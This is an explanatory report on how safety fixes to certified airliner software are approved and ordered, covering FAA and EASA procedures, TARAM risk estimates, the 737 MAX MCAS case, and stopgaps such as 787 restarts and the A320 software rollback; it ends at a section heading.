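# Recertification delays for safety fixes in certified aviation software

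## How airliner software is approved and what a fix must pass through

An airliner's software is part of its design, which a government authority must approve before the aircraft carries passengers. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. If the manufacturer later learns that the software is dangerous and corrects it, the corrected version counts as a changed design, which the authority must also approve. Recertification, in the broad sense, is all the work of getting a changed design approved, whether or not the authority issues a new certificate.

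The fullest public record of such a fix concerns the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after the same flight control software pushed their noses down.

### The type certificate

The FAA approves a design by issuing a type certificate. The conditions are in part 21 of the US aviation regulations, *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, which is available in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The manufacturer submits the drawings and specifications that define the design, together with test reports and computations. The FAA must then find that the design meets the airworthiness rules, or that other features compensate for any rule it doesn't meet and provide an equivalent level of safety. It must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe.

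A type certificate includes operating limitations as well as the design, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Type certificate*, so the approval also covers how crews may fly the aircraft. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is in a condition to fly safely.

The FAA's *Original Design Approval Process* requires an amended or supplemental type certificate for a major design change. A manufacturer needs a new type certificate only when a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly the whole aircraft again. The FAA estimates that an amended certificate for a new model takes three to five years and a certificate for a new type takes five to nine. In January 2012, Boeing applied for an amended certificate for the MAX, the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that dates from 1967. The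 FAA granted it on 8 March 2017.

### MCAS and the two crashes

Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the MAX to meet a certification rule. The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. The FAA (2020) explained in its review of the aircraft that near a stall or in hard maneuvers, this made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) rose too high in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail.

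The original version of MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor. If that sensor falsely read high, MCAS pushed the nose down in ordinary flight. A pilot could counter with the electric trim switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again. Repeated pushes could move the stabilizer so far that pulling back on the column no longer held the nose up. The flight manual and crew training did not mention MCAS, according to the Indonesian investigators' statement in HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

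On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after takeoff from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The plane's replacement sensor had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

Boeing could not simply delete MCAS, because without it or an equivalent the MAX would have failed the handling rules that MCAS was there to satisfy. A fix to certified software has to remove the danger and still meet every requirement that the faulty software met.

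### Who makes the findings

Much of the checking behind a type certificate happens inside the manufacturer. US law lets the FAA give a company an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a unit of the company's employees makes approval findings on the agency's behalf. The company pays these employees, but they answer to the FAA when they act for it, according to *Organization Designation Authorization*, a guide by the law firm Adams and Reese. The FAA reviews the unit's work and issues the type certificate itself. Under the eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization*, the company must protect unit members from conflicting duties and other interference, and no member may issue an approval until the FAA has made any findings it has reserved for itself.

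That last provision lets the FAA choose how much work to reserve for itself. Insurance Journal (2020), citing an inspector general's timeline, reported that the FAA first kept the review of MCAS, then handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process. By 2016, Boeing's engineers were responsible for 87 percent of the MAX's certification work, including the flight control and stabilizer plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

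The FAA defends delegation by saying that it has never let companies certify themselves and that delegation multiplies the expertise available to it. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the audit by the Department of Transportation OIG, the inspector general's office that oversees the FAA. The auditors concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, so too little of whatever expertise Boeing had on the system had reached the regulator. They also judged that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not make its members independent enough. Yet they found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, so the fault lay largely in the process.

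Delegation affects how long a fix takes, because a company unit can make findings as the engineering proceeds, while findings the FAA reserves must wait for its own staff. The FAA reserved all findings for the MCAS correction. It has since renewed Boeing's ODA for three years, in May 2025, and from 20 July 2026 it again let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2026). Those certificates concern whether a finished aircraft matches the approved design and do not determine who approves changes to that design.

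FAA approval does not bind other countries. The State of Design is the country with authority over the organization responsible for a design. For Boeing, that is the United States, with the FAA acting as its agent. Other authorities validate the home authority's work by examining its findings and the manufacturer's data and reaching their own decision. The FAA does the same for imported aircraft. Each country then decides whether the aircraft on its own register may fly. When the FAA cleared the corrected MAX in 2020, it could only recommend that other countries adopt the same changes.

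### Directives and service bulletins

The FAA issues a type certificate based on what it knows at the time. If a danger emerges later, the agency can issue an airworthiness directive (AD), a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition. The eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* requires the FAA to find first that an unsafe condition exists in the product and that it is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The second finding can be harder to establish for a cracked part, which may be a single bad casting, but a software defect usually satisfies it at once because every aircraft with that version carries the same code.

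An operator that ignores a directive breaks the law each time it flies the aircraft. Anyone may propose another way to comply, or a different deadline, and may use it if the responsible FAA manager agrees that it is safe enough. Some operators may also fly an uncorrected aircraft to a repair base. A single directive can require many changes. The one that returned the MAX to service required new flight control software, new display software, revised crew procedures and rerouted wiring, as well as a sensor test and a readiness flight before each aircraft resumed service, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*.

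A service bulletin from the manufacturer tells owners how to inspect or modify an aircraft, and on its own it is generally not binding. Manufacturers print "Mandatory" or "Alert" on bulletins they consider urgent, but the FAA's *Service Bulletins and the Aircraft Owner* (2023) explains that even these are only advice for aircraft under the general operating rules, which cover most private flying, unless a directive includes them. Airlines work under stricter rules, and an FAA legal interpretation notes that their maintenance programs sometimes require them to follow bulletins. Once a directive incorporates a bulletin, the bulletin's instructions become legally binding, and the directive prevails if the two conflict.

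The FAA can issue a directive by three legal routes, which the FAA's *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* describes:

- **Proposal with public comment.** This is the standard route. The FAA publishes a proposed rule, collects comments, answers the substantive ones and then issues the final rule.
- **Final rule effective at once.** If the danger requires correction in less than 60 days, the FAA may adopt the rule without prior comment and invite comments afterward.
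- **Emergency directive.** The FAA sends the order straight to known owners and operators. It binds those who receive it, and the agency later publishes it as a final rule to bind everyone else, according to the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directives*.

The faster routes shorten only the legal procedure. Engineers must still write the software and the FAA must still approve it before it goes on an aircraft, so in the first days after an accident an emergency directive can usually require only an inspection, a limit or a new procedure. The FAA issued one for the MAX on 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash. It gave pilots revised instructions but did not change MCAS.

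### The steps of a fix

A safety fix normally passes through eight steps between the discovery of a defect and the correction of the fleet. The steps can overlap, and FAA guidance lets the agency's specialists skip some when circumstances call for it.

| Step | What happens | Who controls the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report | The manufacturer tells the FAA about the defect | The manufacturer, which has 24 hours once it determines that a reportable defect has occurred |
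| 2. Risk rating | FAA specialists estimate the danger, for airliners with a method called TARAM, and the Corrective Action Review Board (CARB) decides whether the condition is unsafe | The FAA |
| 3. Stopgap | The FAA orders a temporary measure, such as a crew procedure or a grounding | The FAA, then the airlines that carry it out |
| 4. Redesign | Engineers devise and write the correction | The manufacturer and its suppliers |
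| 5. Renewed evidence | The manufacturer repeats the analyses and tests that the change affects, including those that the software standard DO-178C requires | The manufacturer and its suppliers |
| 6. Approval | The FAA, or company staff acting for it, finds that the changed design meets the rules; other authorities validate the result | The FAA, then each foreign authority |
| 7. Order to install | The FAA issues an airworthiness directive, often with the manufacturer's bulletin inside it | The FAA, with added time for public comment on the standard route |
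| 8. Installation | Airlines load the software and do any related work | The airlines, up to the directive's deadline |

The manufacturer must report a failure on the FAA's list within 24 hours of determining that it has occurred, but the company may investigate for some time before making that determination. The regulations set no fixed deadline for the risk rating, the redesign or the approval.

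The manufacturer therefore controls much of the middle of the process. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* makes the manufacturer responsible for developing the design change, and the agency cannot approve a correction until the manufacturer submits one. The FAA can lengthen the manufacturer's steps by rejecting its evidence or adding to the list of faults to correct, and a manufacturer can lengthen the FAA's approval by submitting weak evidence. Judging whether certification caused a long delay requires knowing which step took the time, and whether the work was new checking or the repair of earlier mistakes.

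### Two opposite effects

A software fix cannot enter service until an aviation authority accepts the evidence for it, even if its developers believe it is safer than the current version. In the meantime, airlines fly with the defective version, fly under a stopgap measure or ground the aircraft. Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, told congressional investigators in 2019 that manufacturers can produce anything they want, but "they cannot deliver" what the FAA has not approved.

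Bahrami was discussing a change that FAA specialists thought made an aircraft less safe. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) recounts that Boeing built about 40 sets of 787 wings without a copper foil that protects the fuel tanks from lightning, before it had approval to omit the foil. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on 22 February 2019, and FAA management reversed that decision a week later. The reversal illustrates that requiring approval does not guarantee that the specialists' judgment will prevail. The same requirement applies to changes that add protection.

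The same authority can compel a fix that a manufacturer or an airline would postpone. Advice alone does not reliably get a fix made. In July 2017 a Cessna T337 with faulty fuel gauges ran out of fuel and crashed, leaving both occupants with minor injuries. The manufacturer had published a "mandatory" bulletin calling for regular inspections of the gauges, but the aircraft's logbooks contained no evidence that anyone had done them. If a directive had required the inspections, each flight without them would have violated federal law.

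## Deciding whether aircraft may fly while the fix is made

When the FAA learns of a defect in an airliner, it must decide whether airlines may keep flying the aircraft while the manufacturer prepares a fix. Grounding an aircraft type for every known defect would stop much of air travel, so the agency estimates how many people the defect is likely to kill and compares that number with a guideline. In the 132 days between the two 737 MAX crashes, the FAA let the aircraft fly under a pilot procedure while Boeing rewrote the software.

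### Estimating the danger

For airliners, FAA engineers use the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The handbook in force in 2018 dated from 2011. The agency released a draft replacement for public comment in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025), a notice from a trade association of aircraft parts makers. The main formula in the draft, the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, gives the number of deaths to expect over the remaining life of the fleet if nobody corrects the defect:

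Expected deaths = F × U × T × Σ × CP × FIR × EO

| Factor | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| F, frequency | How often the condition under study occurs | Once per million flight hours |
| U, utilization | Hours each aircraft flies per day | 10 |
| T, time | Days over which the fleet flies with the defect | 10,000 |
| Σ, number of airplanes | Average number of affected aircraft in that time | 1,000 |
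| CP, conditional probability | Chance that the condition leads to a crash or other unsafe outcome | 1 in 100 |
| FIR, fatal injury ratio | Share of the people on board whom such an outcome kills | 0.8 |
| EO, exposed occupants | People on board, usually counted as the aircraft's full capacity | 200 |

The example values describe an invented airliner whose software reacts dangerously to a false sensor reading. The fleet will fly 100 million hours (10 × 10,000 × 1,000). At one false reading per million hours, crews will face 100 false readings. If one crew in 100 fails to recover, the fleet will have one crash, which kills 80 percent of the 200 people on board, for an expected total of 160 deaths.

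For a part that breaks at random, engineers can often take F from service records. A software error has no random failure rate, because it is present on every flight. For such design errors, engineers following the handbook use the frequency of another event in the chain that leads to the accident. In the example, and in a case like MCAS, that event is the false sensor reading.

The guideline is 3 expected deaths for aircraft with at least 150 people on board. For smaller aircraft, engineers leave out the number of occupants and compare the result with 0.02 (3 divided by 150). This prevents a small aircraft from appearing safer just because it carries fewer passengers.

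Engineers also calculate the risk to one person per flight hour, which is F × CP × FIR. The guideline for this risk is 1 in 10 million. In the example it is about 1 in 125 million, well below the guideline. The expected deaths across the fleet are still more than 50 times the guideline for fleet deaths, because the fleet flies so many hours that a very small risk to each passenger adds up.

The conditional probability can be much harder to establish than the other factors. It combines the chances of everything else that has to go wrong, including the crew's response. Engineers should take it from service records or tests if they can, and otherwise from sources such as simulation, certification data and expert opinion. If those are also lacking, they use their own judgment.

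An example in the handbook shows how much can depend on that judgment. Nine capacitors in an airliner's entertainment system had short-circuited in 8.64 million flight hours, and one had burned through its case. The engineer assumed that one burn-through in 20 would start an uncontrolled fire. The result was 0.03, above the guideline of 0.02, so the defect appeared to warrant a directive. If the engineer had assumed one in 40, the result would have been 0.015, below the guideline.

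### From the estimate to a deadline

The same formula gives the time available for a fix. Engineers set the expected deaths equal to the guideline and solve for the number of days. In the example, the fleet flies 10,000 hours a day and the defect causes an average of 0.016 deaths a day, so expected deaths reach the guideline of 3 after about 188 days. The FAA order in force in 2018 already required engineers to calculate this time.

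The period starts when the FAA's review board decides that the defect needs mandatory correction. It must cover designing the fix, the legal work on the directive and installation. Airlines correct their aircraft gradually, so engineers who lack a better estimate count only half of the installation period. If the manufacturer needed 120 days to produce approved software, and the FAA wrote the directive during those 120 days, airlines could have up to 135 days to install the software.

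The deadline depends on the crew's assumed performance. If ten crews in 100 failed to recover instead of one, the deadline would shrink from 188 days to 19. A stopgap that lowers the risk leaves more time for the permanent fix, and engineers recalculate the deadline using the reduced risk.

The 2025 draft sets a stricter limit of one expected death for the first response to a fatal airline accident, when the aim is to prevent a second. In the example, that leaves about 62 days. The draft treats all these figures as maximums, and the FAA's general policy is to correct an unacceptable risk as soon as reasonably practical. If the risk to one person exceeds 1 in a million per flight hour, the FAA should consider urgent action. If it exceeds 1 in 100,000, airliners should not carry passengers for any length of time.

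### What the review board decides

The FAA's internal order *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2023) requires the Corrective Action Review Board (CARB) to review any defect whose estimated risk is above two-thirds of the guideline, and every proposed directive regardless of the estimate. The board would therefore have reviewed the entertainment system defect even if the engineer had assumed half as many fires.

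The manager of the responsible certification branch chairs the board with a technical adviser. At least three other engineers take part, as do specialists in flight testing, production and aircraft operation. Before the meeting, a qualified person who did not perform the risk analysis must review its assumptions.

The board can accept the recommended action, choose another or postpone the decision to get more information. If the members cannot agree, the branch manager decides. The guidelines do not require any particular action. The board may leave a defect uncorrected even when the risk exceeds the guidelines, but the branch manager must then sign a memo accepting that risk.

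In urgent cases, the FAA can issue an emergency directive before its engineers complete the full risk analysis. The engineers must complete it afterward, and the findings may lead to further action.

### The directive of November 2018

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a bulletin for the MAX operations manual on 6 November 2018, and the FAA issued emergency directive 2018-23-51 a day later, according to AIN's *Emergency AD Addresses Faulty Sensors in Boeing 737 Max* (2018). The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2018) lists the possible results of a false angle-of-attack reading as difficulty controlling the aircraft, a steep nose-down attitude, a large loss of altitude and "possible impact with terrain."

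The directive required airlines to put a procedure in the flight manual for a runaway stabilizer, which is one that keeps moving when the pilots have not commanded it. Pilots were to switch off the electric motor that moves the stabilizer and then adjust it by hand with a wheel in the cockpit. They already had this procedure, and the directive restated it for the case of a false sensor reading.

The FAA also published the directive in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 6 December. That version cut off the last sentence of the procedure, so the agency published the corrected text five days later as *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018).

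In TARAM's terms, the directive could lower only the conditional probability. Sensors would fail as often as before, and MCAS would still push the nose down when they did. The aircraft's safety therefore depended on how many crews would recognize the problem and carry out the procedure in time.

### The estimate of 15 more crashes

The FAA's risk analysis estimated that there could be as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if MCAS was not corrected. The analysis became public at a House committee hearing on 11 December 2019. Aerospace America says the FAA completed it in December 2018, while a Dow Jones report, ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* (2019), says November. Dow Jones put the projected average at one fatal crash every two or three years, a far greater danger than the FAA or Boeing had indicated in public.

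Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said the FAA had also concluded that 99 of 100 crews could follow the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). If the FAA used that figure to project 15 crashes, it expected crews to face about 1,500 dangerous MCAS activations. If five crews in 100 failed instead of one, the same calculation would give 75 crashes.

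The FAA had little basis for choosing between those two failure rates. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2023 that the agency lacked quantifiable data on pilot reactions, as HSToday reported. The Lion Air crash was weak evidence for either rate. It was a single accident, and its crew had failed to recover without a description of MCAS in their manual or the warning that the directive now gave other crews.

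The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that neither the FAA's 2011 handbook nor its order at the time explained how to take this uncertainty into account. It warned that a risk estimate without its uncertainty could mislead the people who rely on it. The revised FAA order advises engineers to repeat the calculation with different assumptions when uncertainty is high. It also requires them to share data on pilot responses with certification staff, who can then check the assumptions behind the original approval.

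Stephen Dickson, who became FAA administrator after both crashes, defended the decision to keep the MAX flying. He told the committee that the agency had believed the emergency directive was sufficient and that "immediate aggressive action was being taken," according to Aerospace America. The inspector general found that the FAA's response was consistent with its process for assessing risk after an accident. That finding partly supports Dickson's defense, but it doesn't show whether the process was good enough. According to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*, the inspector general also recommended that the FAA document its decisions on grounding aircraft, and the FAA's guidance on assessing risk after accidents was about a decade old.

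Defenders can also point out that the 15 crashes were projected over several decades without a fix, and the FAA expected one within months. At a rate of one crash every two or three years, the chance of at least one crash in 132 days is between 11 and 17 percent. The projected chance would have been lower, because the MAX had been in service for less than two years and the fleet was still small.

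However, a small fleet did not necessarily make the wait acceptable. The two crashes killed an average of 173 people each, so fifteen such crashes would kill about 2,600. Spread evenly over 30 to 45 years, that is 3 deaths every 13 to 19 days. If the fleet in late 2018 was a tenth of its average lifetime size, that period would be roughly four to six months. Boeing's target date for the redesign was 12 April 2019, more than five months after the first crash. Even assuming that 99 of 100 crews would cope, the plan was close to the three-death limit before allowing any time for installation. It would have exceeded the one-death limit in the 2025 draft, which would have allowed only six to nine weeks.

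Michael Stumo, whose daughter died in the Ethiopian crash, accepted in *Statement of Michael Stumo* (2020) that people could argue about what the FAA and Boeing should have known before the first crash. After it, he wrote, "there is no excuse." In his view, the FAA knew that MCAS was a problem and blamed the pilots instead of grounding the aircraft.

A December 2020 law requires the FAA to notify the responsible congressional committees of the findings of its TARAM risk analysis after a fatal airliner accident if the agency expects to issue a directive to correct the design. The law does not require the agency to ground the aircraft while it works on the correction.

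### Whether approval delayed the fix

When the second MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, Boeing was 33 days from its target date for the redesigned software. The Wall Street Journal reported that the federal government shutdown had delayed the project by five weeks and that Boeing and the FAA had spent a long time on technical disagreements. The FAA denied that the shutdown had affected the work.

The dates make the claim about the shutdown worth taking seriously. The shutdown lasted 35 days, from 22 December 2018 to 25 January 2019. If it delayed the whole project by that long, Boeing would otherwise have been due to finish the redesign on 8 March, two days before the crash.

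However, some work on MCAS continued during the shutdown. The FAA put detailed questions to Boeing at a series of meetings in early January, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. These meetings are evidence against a complete halt, but they do not prove that the FAA's denial was accurate, because other parts of the project may have stopped. Boeing's engineers could also have kept working on the software while FAA staff were away, in which case the time lost would have been less than five weeks.

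The technical disagreements may have taken longer, but at least some of that time was spent on necessary checks. Insurance Journal reported that FAA certification engineers were reviewing MCAS in detail for the first time. The FAA then concluded that Boeing's original information was too unclear and incomplete for an independent reviewer to understand MCAS fully. FAA managers were still reviewing the report containing that conclusion when the second aircraft crashed.

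The FAA was therefore doing work in early 2019 that it should have done before it approved the MAX in 2017. An earlier review might have shortened the wait or made the correction unnecessary. Skipping the review in 2019 would have saved time, but engineers would have had to approve changes to a system they were still learning about. The available evidence indicates that approval took up part of the 132 days, but it does not establish how many days a well-run process would have saved.

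It is also impossible to know whether an earlier fix would have prevented the Ethiopian crash. Boeing's target covered only the redesign, and airlines would still have needed time to install it. Even if the shutdown caused the full five-week delay, without it Ethiopian Airlines would have had only two days to load the software on the aircraft that crashed. Boeing also made further changes before the FAA approved the software in November 2020, so it is uncertain whether the early March 2019 version would have been adequate.

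Regulators could have grounded the MAX before the software fix was finished. An FAA order would have applied only to US aircraft, but if Ethiopia had also grounded its MAXs, the one that crashed on 10 March would not have been carrying passengers.

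## Stopgaps: operating limits, restarts and return to earlier software

Five stopgaps can protect passengers until an authority approves a permanent fix: a pilot procedure, an operating limit, a periodic restart, a rollback to an earlier approved version of the software, and grounding, which is the most drastic. Authorities can order any of them within days once they know what is needed. The measures differ more in their cost and in which defects they can contain than in how quickly they can be ordered.

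| Stopgap | Example of its speed | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot procedure | 737 MAX, 2018: ordered nine days after the first crash | Crew attention and training | The crew does not recognize the problem or reacts too late |
| Operating limit | Airbus A350, 2017: in force two days after the order | Flights that airlines must delay or cancel | The danger arises in conditions that the limit does not cover |
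| Periodic restart | Boeing 787, 2015: first restart due about two weeks after the order | About an hour of work each time | Staff miss a restart, or the defect does not depend on running time |
| Rollback | Airbus A320, 2025: nearly all aircraft done in three days | A few hours of work, disrupted flights and the loss of newer improvements | No earlier version is both safe and approved for the aircraft |
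| Grounding | 737 MAX, 2019: ordered three days after the second crash | All the aircraft's passenger service | Regulators order it too late |

### Pilot procedures and operating limits

A pilot procedure, such as the one the FAA ordered for the MAX in November 2018, is easy to introduce because it changes only the manual, but crews must remember the right steps under pressure.

A cockpit display can list the steps for a crew to follow when a fault occurs. In 2018 the FAA ordered A350 operators to update the flight manual with new procedures for faults in the inboard ailerons, which are control surfaces on the wings. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) kept that requirement and added a change to the procedures on the cockpit display. Until an airline updated the display, a crew that relied on it could have missed the new procedures.

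An operating limit bars flights in the conditions that make a defect dangerous. The A350's hydraulic fluid is cooled inside its fuel tanks, and in 2017 Airbus found that overheated fluid could ignite the fuel vapor if the system that keeps the vapor from burning had also failed. On 21 August, Airbus revised the list of faults with which an A350 may depart, and EASA's *AD 2017-0154-E* (2017) made the revision mandatory the next day, effective 24 August. Airlines could keep flying A350s that had none of the faults the revision ruled out. A limit on departures offers less protection against a fault that first appears in flight.

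The permanent fix was a change to the hydraulic control software. Although the change needed approval, Airbus had the corrected software ready when it issued a bulletin on 6 October, 45 days after the emergency order. EASA's *AD 2017-0200* (2017) followed four days later.

### Restarts

Some software becomes dangerous only after it has run for a long time, and switching the power off and on resets it. Boeing found such a defect during laboratory tests of the 787's generator control units, the computers that manage its electrical generators. After 248 days of continuous power, a software counter in each unit overflows, the unit enters a failsafe mode, and its generator stops supplying power.

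The 248 days match a common way of storing time. A signed 32-bit counter can hold values only up to 2^31 − 1. If it counts hundredths of a second, it overflows at 2^31 counts:

2^31 ÷ 100 = about 21,474,836 seconds

21,474,836 ÷ 86,400 seconds per day = about 248.6 days

The 787 has four main generator control units, so the failure of one normally leaves three working. The extra units gave no protection against this fault, because all four ran the same software. If staff switched on all four at the same time, they would fail at the same time, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, even in flight. The crew could then lose control.

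Boeing sent operators instructions on 19 April 2015. Four days later, the FAA issued a directive requiring airlines to switch off the power at least every 120 days (Federal Register, 2015). An aircraft that missed one restart would still reach the next on day 240, before the counter overflowed. The FAA estimated the cost at one hour of labor, or $85, per restart.

The A350 had a similar defect with a much shorter period. After 149 hours of continuous power, just over six days, some of its electronic systems could lose contact with the aircraft's data network. Operators had reported effects ranging from the loss of a backup to the complete loss of a function. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0129* (2017) required a restart at least every 149 hours, which left no margin for a missed restart. An A350 kept powered between restarts would need about 59 a year, compared with three or four for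 a 787. EASA dealt with the same defect in *AD 2017-0209R1*, which cites a bulletin for the A380.

| | Boeing 787 | Airbus A350 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority orders restarts | 23 April 2015 | 25 July 2017 |
| Manufacturer issues first bulletin for corrected software | 22 December 2015 | 14 August 2018 |
| Time from order to bulletin | 8 months | Almost 13 months |
| Authority acts on the corrected software | October 2018: FAA makes it mandatory | July 2019: EASA accepts it as an alternative to restarts |
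| Installation deadline | 20 November 2019 | None in that directive |

In May 2015, Avionics Today's *Boeing 787 power issue to receive software fix* (2015) reported that Boeing expected to release a software update for the 787 later that year, and it did. Making the update mandatory took longer. The FAA did not propose requiring it until August 2017 and took another 14 months to issue the final rule. The rule's deadline fell more than four and a half years after the first restart order.

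Airlines could install the software sooner, but the labor costs gave them little reason to. The FAA estimated that installing it took five hours, plus up to 16 for other software that had to be installed first or at the same time. That comes to as much as $1,785 per aircraft. An airline that waited until the deadline would have restarted each aircraft about 14 times, at a cost of about $1,190.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0129R1* let airlines either install the new software on their A350s or continue the restarts. This is reasonable if airlines perform the restarts reliably, but safety then depends on a recurring task that someone could forget.

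The A350's hydraulic fix arrived much faster than the other two, possibly because barring flights costs airlines more than restarting aircraft, which puts more pressure on the manufacturer. Three cases are too few to establish this, and some fixes may have been harder to make.

A restart would not have helped with MCAS, which reacted to a false sensor reading regardless of how long the aircraft had been powered on.

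### The A320 rollback

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The autopilot corrected the movement after four to five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA). The aircraft lost about 100 feet and diverted to Tampa. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database of US accident records.

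The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which help control its pitch and roll. The BEA's preliminary data indicate that the drop probably occurred during a switchover between them. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), traced the weakness to software version L104 on one type of ELAC. In the worst case, the elevator, the tail surface that controls pitch, could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

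Airbus told airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) made this mandatory the same day, and the FAA issued its own emergency directive within hours. Airlines could fly an aircraft up to three times without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. Aircraft of the same type that already had safe software could keep flying.

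Airbus estimated that the alert could affect about 6,000 aircraft. On most of them, mechanics could load the old software into both computers in about three hours. Others needed replacement computers, because either the computer or the aircraft could not accept a software upload. *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident* (Kammel and Philip, Bloomberg, 2025) reports that the simple update would not fix about 1,000 older aircraft.

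By 1 December, three days after the alert, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work, according to Airbus (2025). Either the estimate of 1,000 was too high or airlines had replaced the computers on at least 900 aircraft by then. American Airlines had about 340 aircraft to correct. It scheduled 209 of them for the first night and had four left by early Saturday, according to AirlineGeeks' *Airlines Begin Fleet Fixes After FAA A320 Directive* (2025).

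The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 US aircraft needed the work, at $255 each in labor. The estimate does not include replacement computers, for which the FAA had no reliable price, or the cost of disrupted flights.

The rollback was fast mainly because L103+ was already approved. Airbus did not have to write or test new code, and mechanics could follow tasks already in the maintenance manual. The aircraft also did not need L104 to meet the rules, since Airbus had introduced it under a program of safety improvements that its *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) describes as going beyond regulatory requirements.

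However, the three days do not include the time it took to find the cause. Airbus issued its alert 29 days after the JetBlue incident, and meanwhile airlines carried passengers on aircraft with L104. A rollback can be ordered only after engineers have traced the danger to a particular version, or at least have good reason to suspect that version.

### What investigators have established since

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, released a preliminary report on 29 January 2026, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. The report includes Airbus's early finding that the design of the ELAC software may have contributed to the incident. The NTSB had not determined a cause, and its investigation was still open in May 2026.

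The sun's role is doubtful. A burst of solar particles can flip a bit in a computer's memory, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse, but none was in progress in late October. SIDC's *Single event upset*, from a Belgian center that monitors solar activity, reports that most specialists therefore think a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is more likely. As a stopgap, airlines could avoid flying during solar storms, but that would not have removed the danger because cosmic rays arrive all the time.

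A software update can make an aircraft more vulnerable to radiation by removing or omitting protection against corrupted data. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes two common protections. Several computers can perform the same calculation and outvote one that gives a different answer, and software can keep three copies of critical data to repair a damaged one. Daniels, who helped write the DO-178C software standard, suspects that L104 added a function without enough of either protection, but he presents this as a guess because Airbus had not published the details.

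Responsibility for the code is also unclear. Thales, which makes the computer, told Reuters that it is not responsible for the software the function in question depends on (Hepher, 2025, *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows*).

More than seven months after the rollback, EASA still had not identified a corrected version of L104. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued on 8 July, kept the ban on L104 for the affected aircraft. It also allowed airlines to install other versions that Airbus approves for them, so a corrected successor could enter service without another directive. Airlines also had to update their flight manuals to match the installed software.

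### What a rollback brings back

A rollback removes everything the newer version added, including its safety improvements. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) says L104 makes flight envelope protection more available. This protection stops pilots from flying the aircraft beyond safe limits, such as too slowly or too steeply. Returning to L103+ removed the risk of a sudden elevator movement but gave up that improvement. The exchange was easy to justify because L103+ had already been in service and still met the rules.

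Returning to ELAC software older than version L97+ could have been dangerous and would have violated an earlier FAA directive. The FAA had ordered airlines to replace the older software with L97+, which was better at detecting blocked angle-of-attack sensors, according to the US Department of Transportation. Blocked sensors could trigger the aircraft's protections when they were not needed. An authority therefore has to check what each later version corrected before it orders a rollback.

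### Why the MAX could not use a rollback

The MAX had no earlier safe version of MCAS to restore, because the dangerous design was part of the aircraft when the FAA first approved it in 2017 and was in every approved version of its flight control software. The previous 737 model flew safely without MCAS, but the FAA had never approved that model's software for the MAX. Unlike the A320, which met its rules without L104, the MAX needed MCAS or an equivalent to meet the handling rules.

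This left the FAA to choose between a pilot procedure and a grounding until Boeing produced new software. A grounding protects passengers even when nobody knows the cause, and unlike a procedure, it does not depend on how well crews perform. But its cost grows every day until the fix is ready, which gives regulators a reason to wait for stronger evidence. The FAA did not ground the MAX until three days after the second crash.

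## Redoing the software evidence after a change

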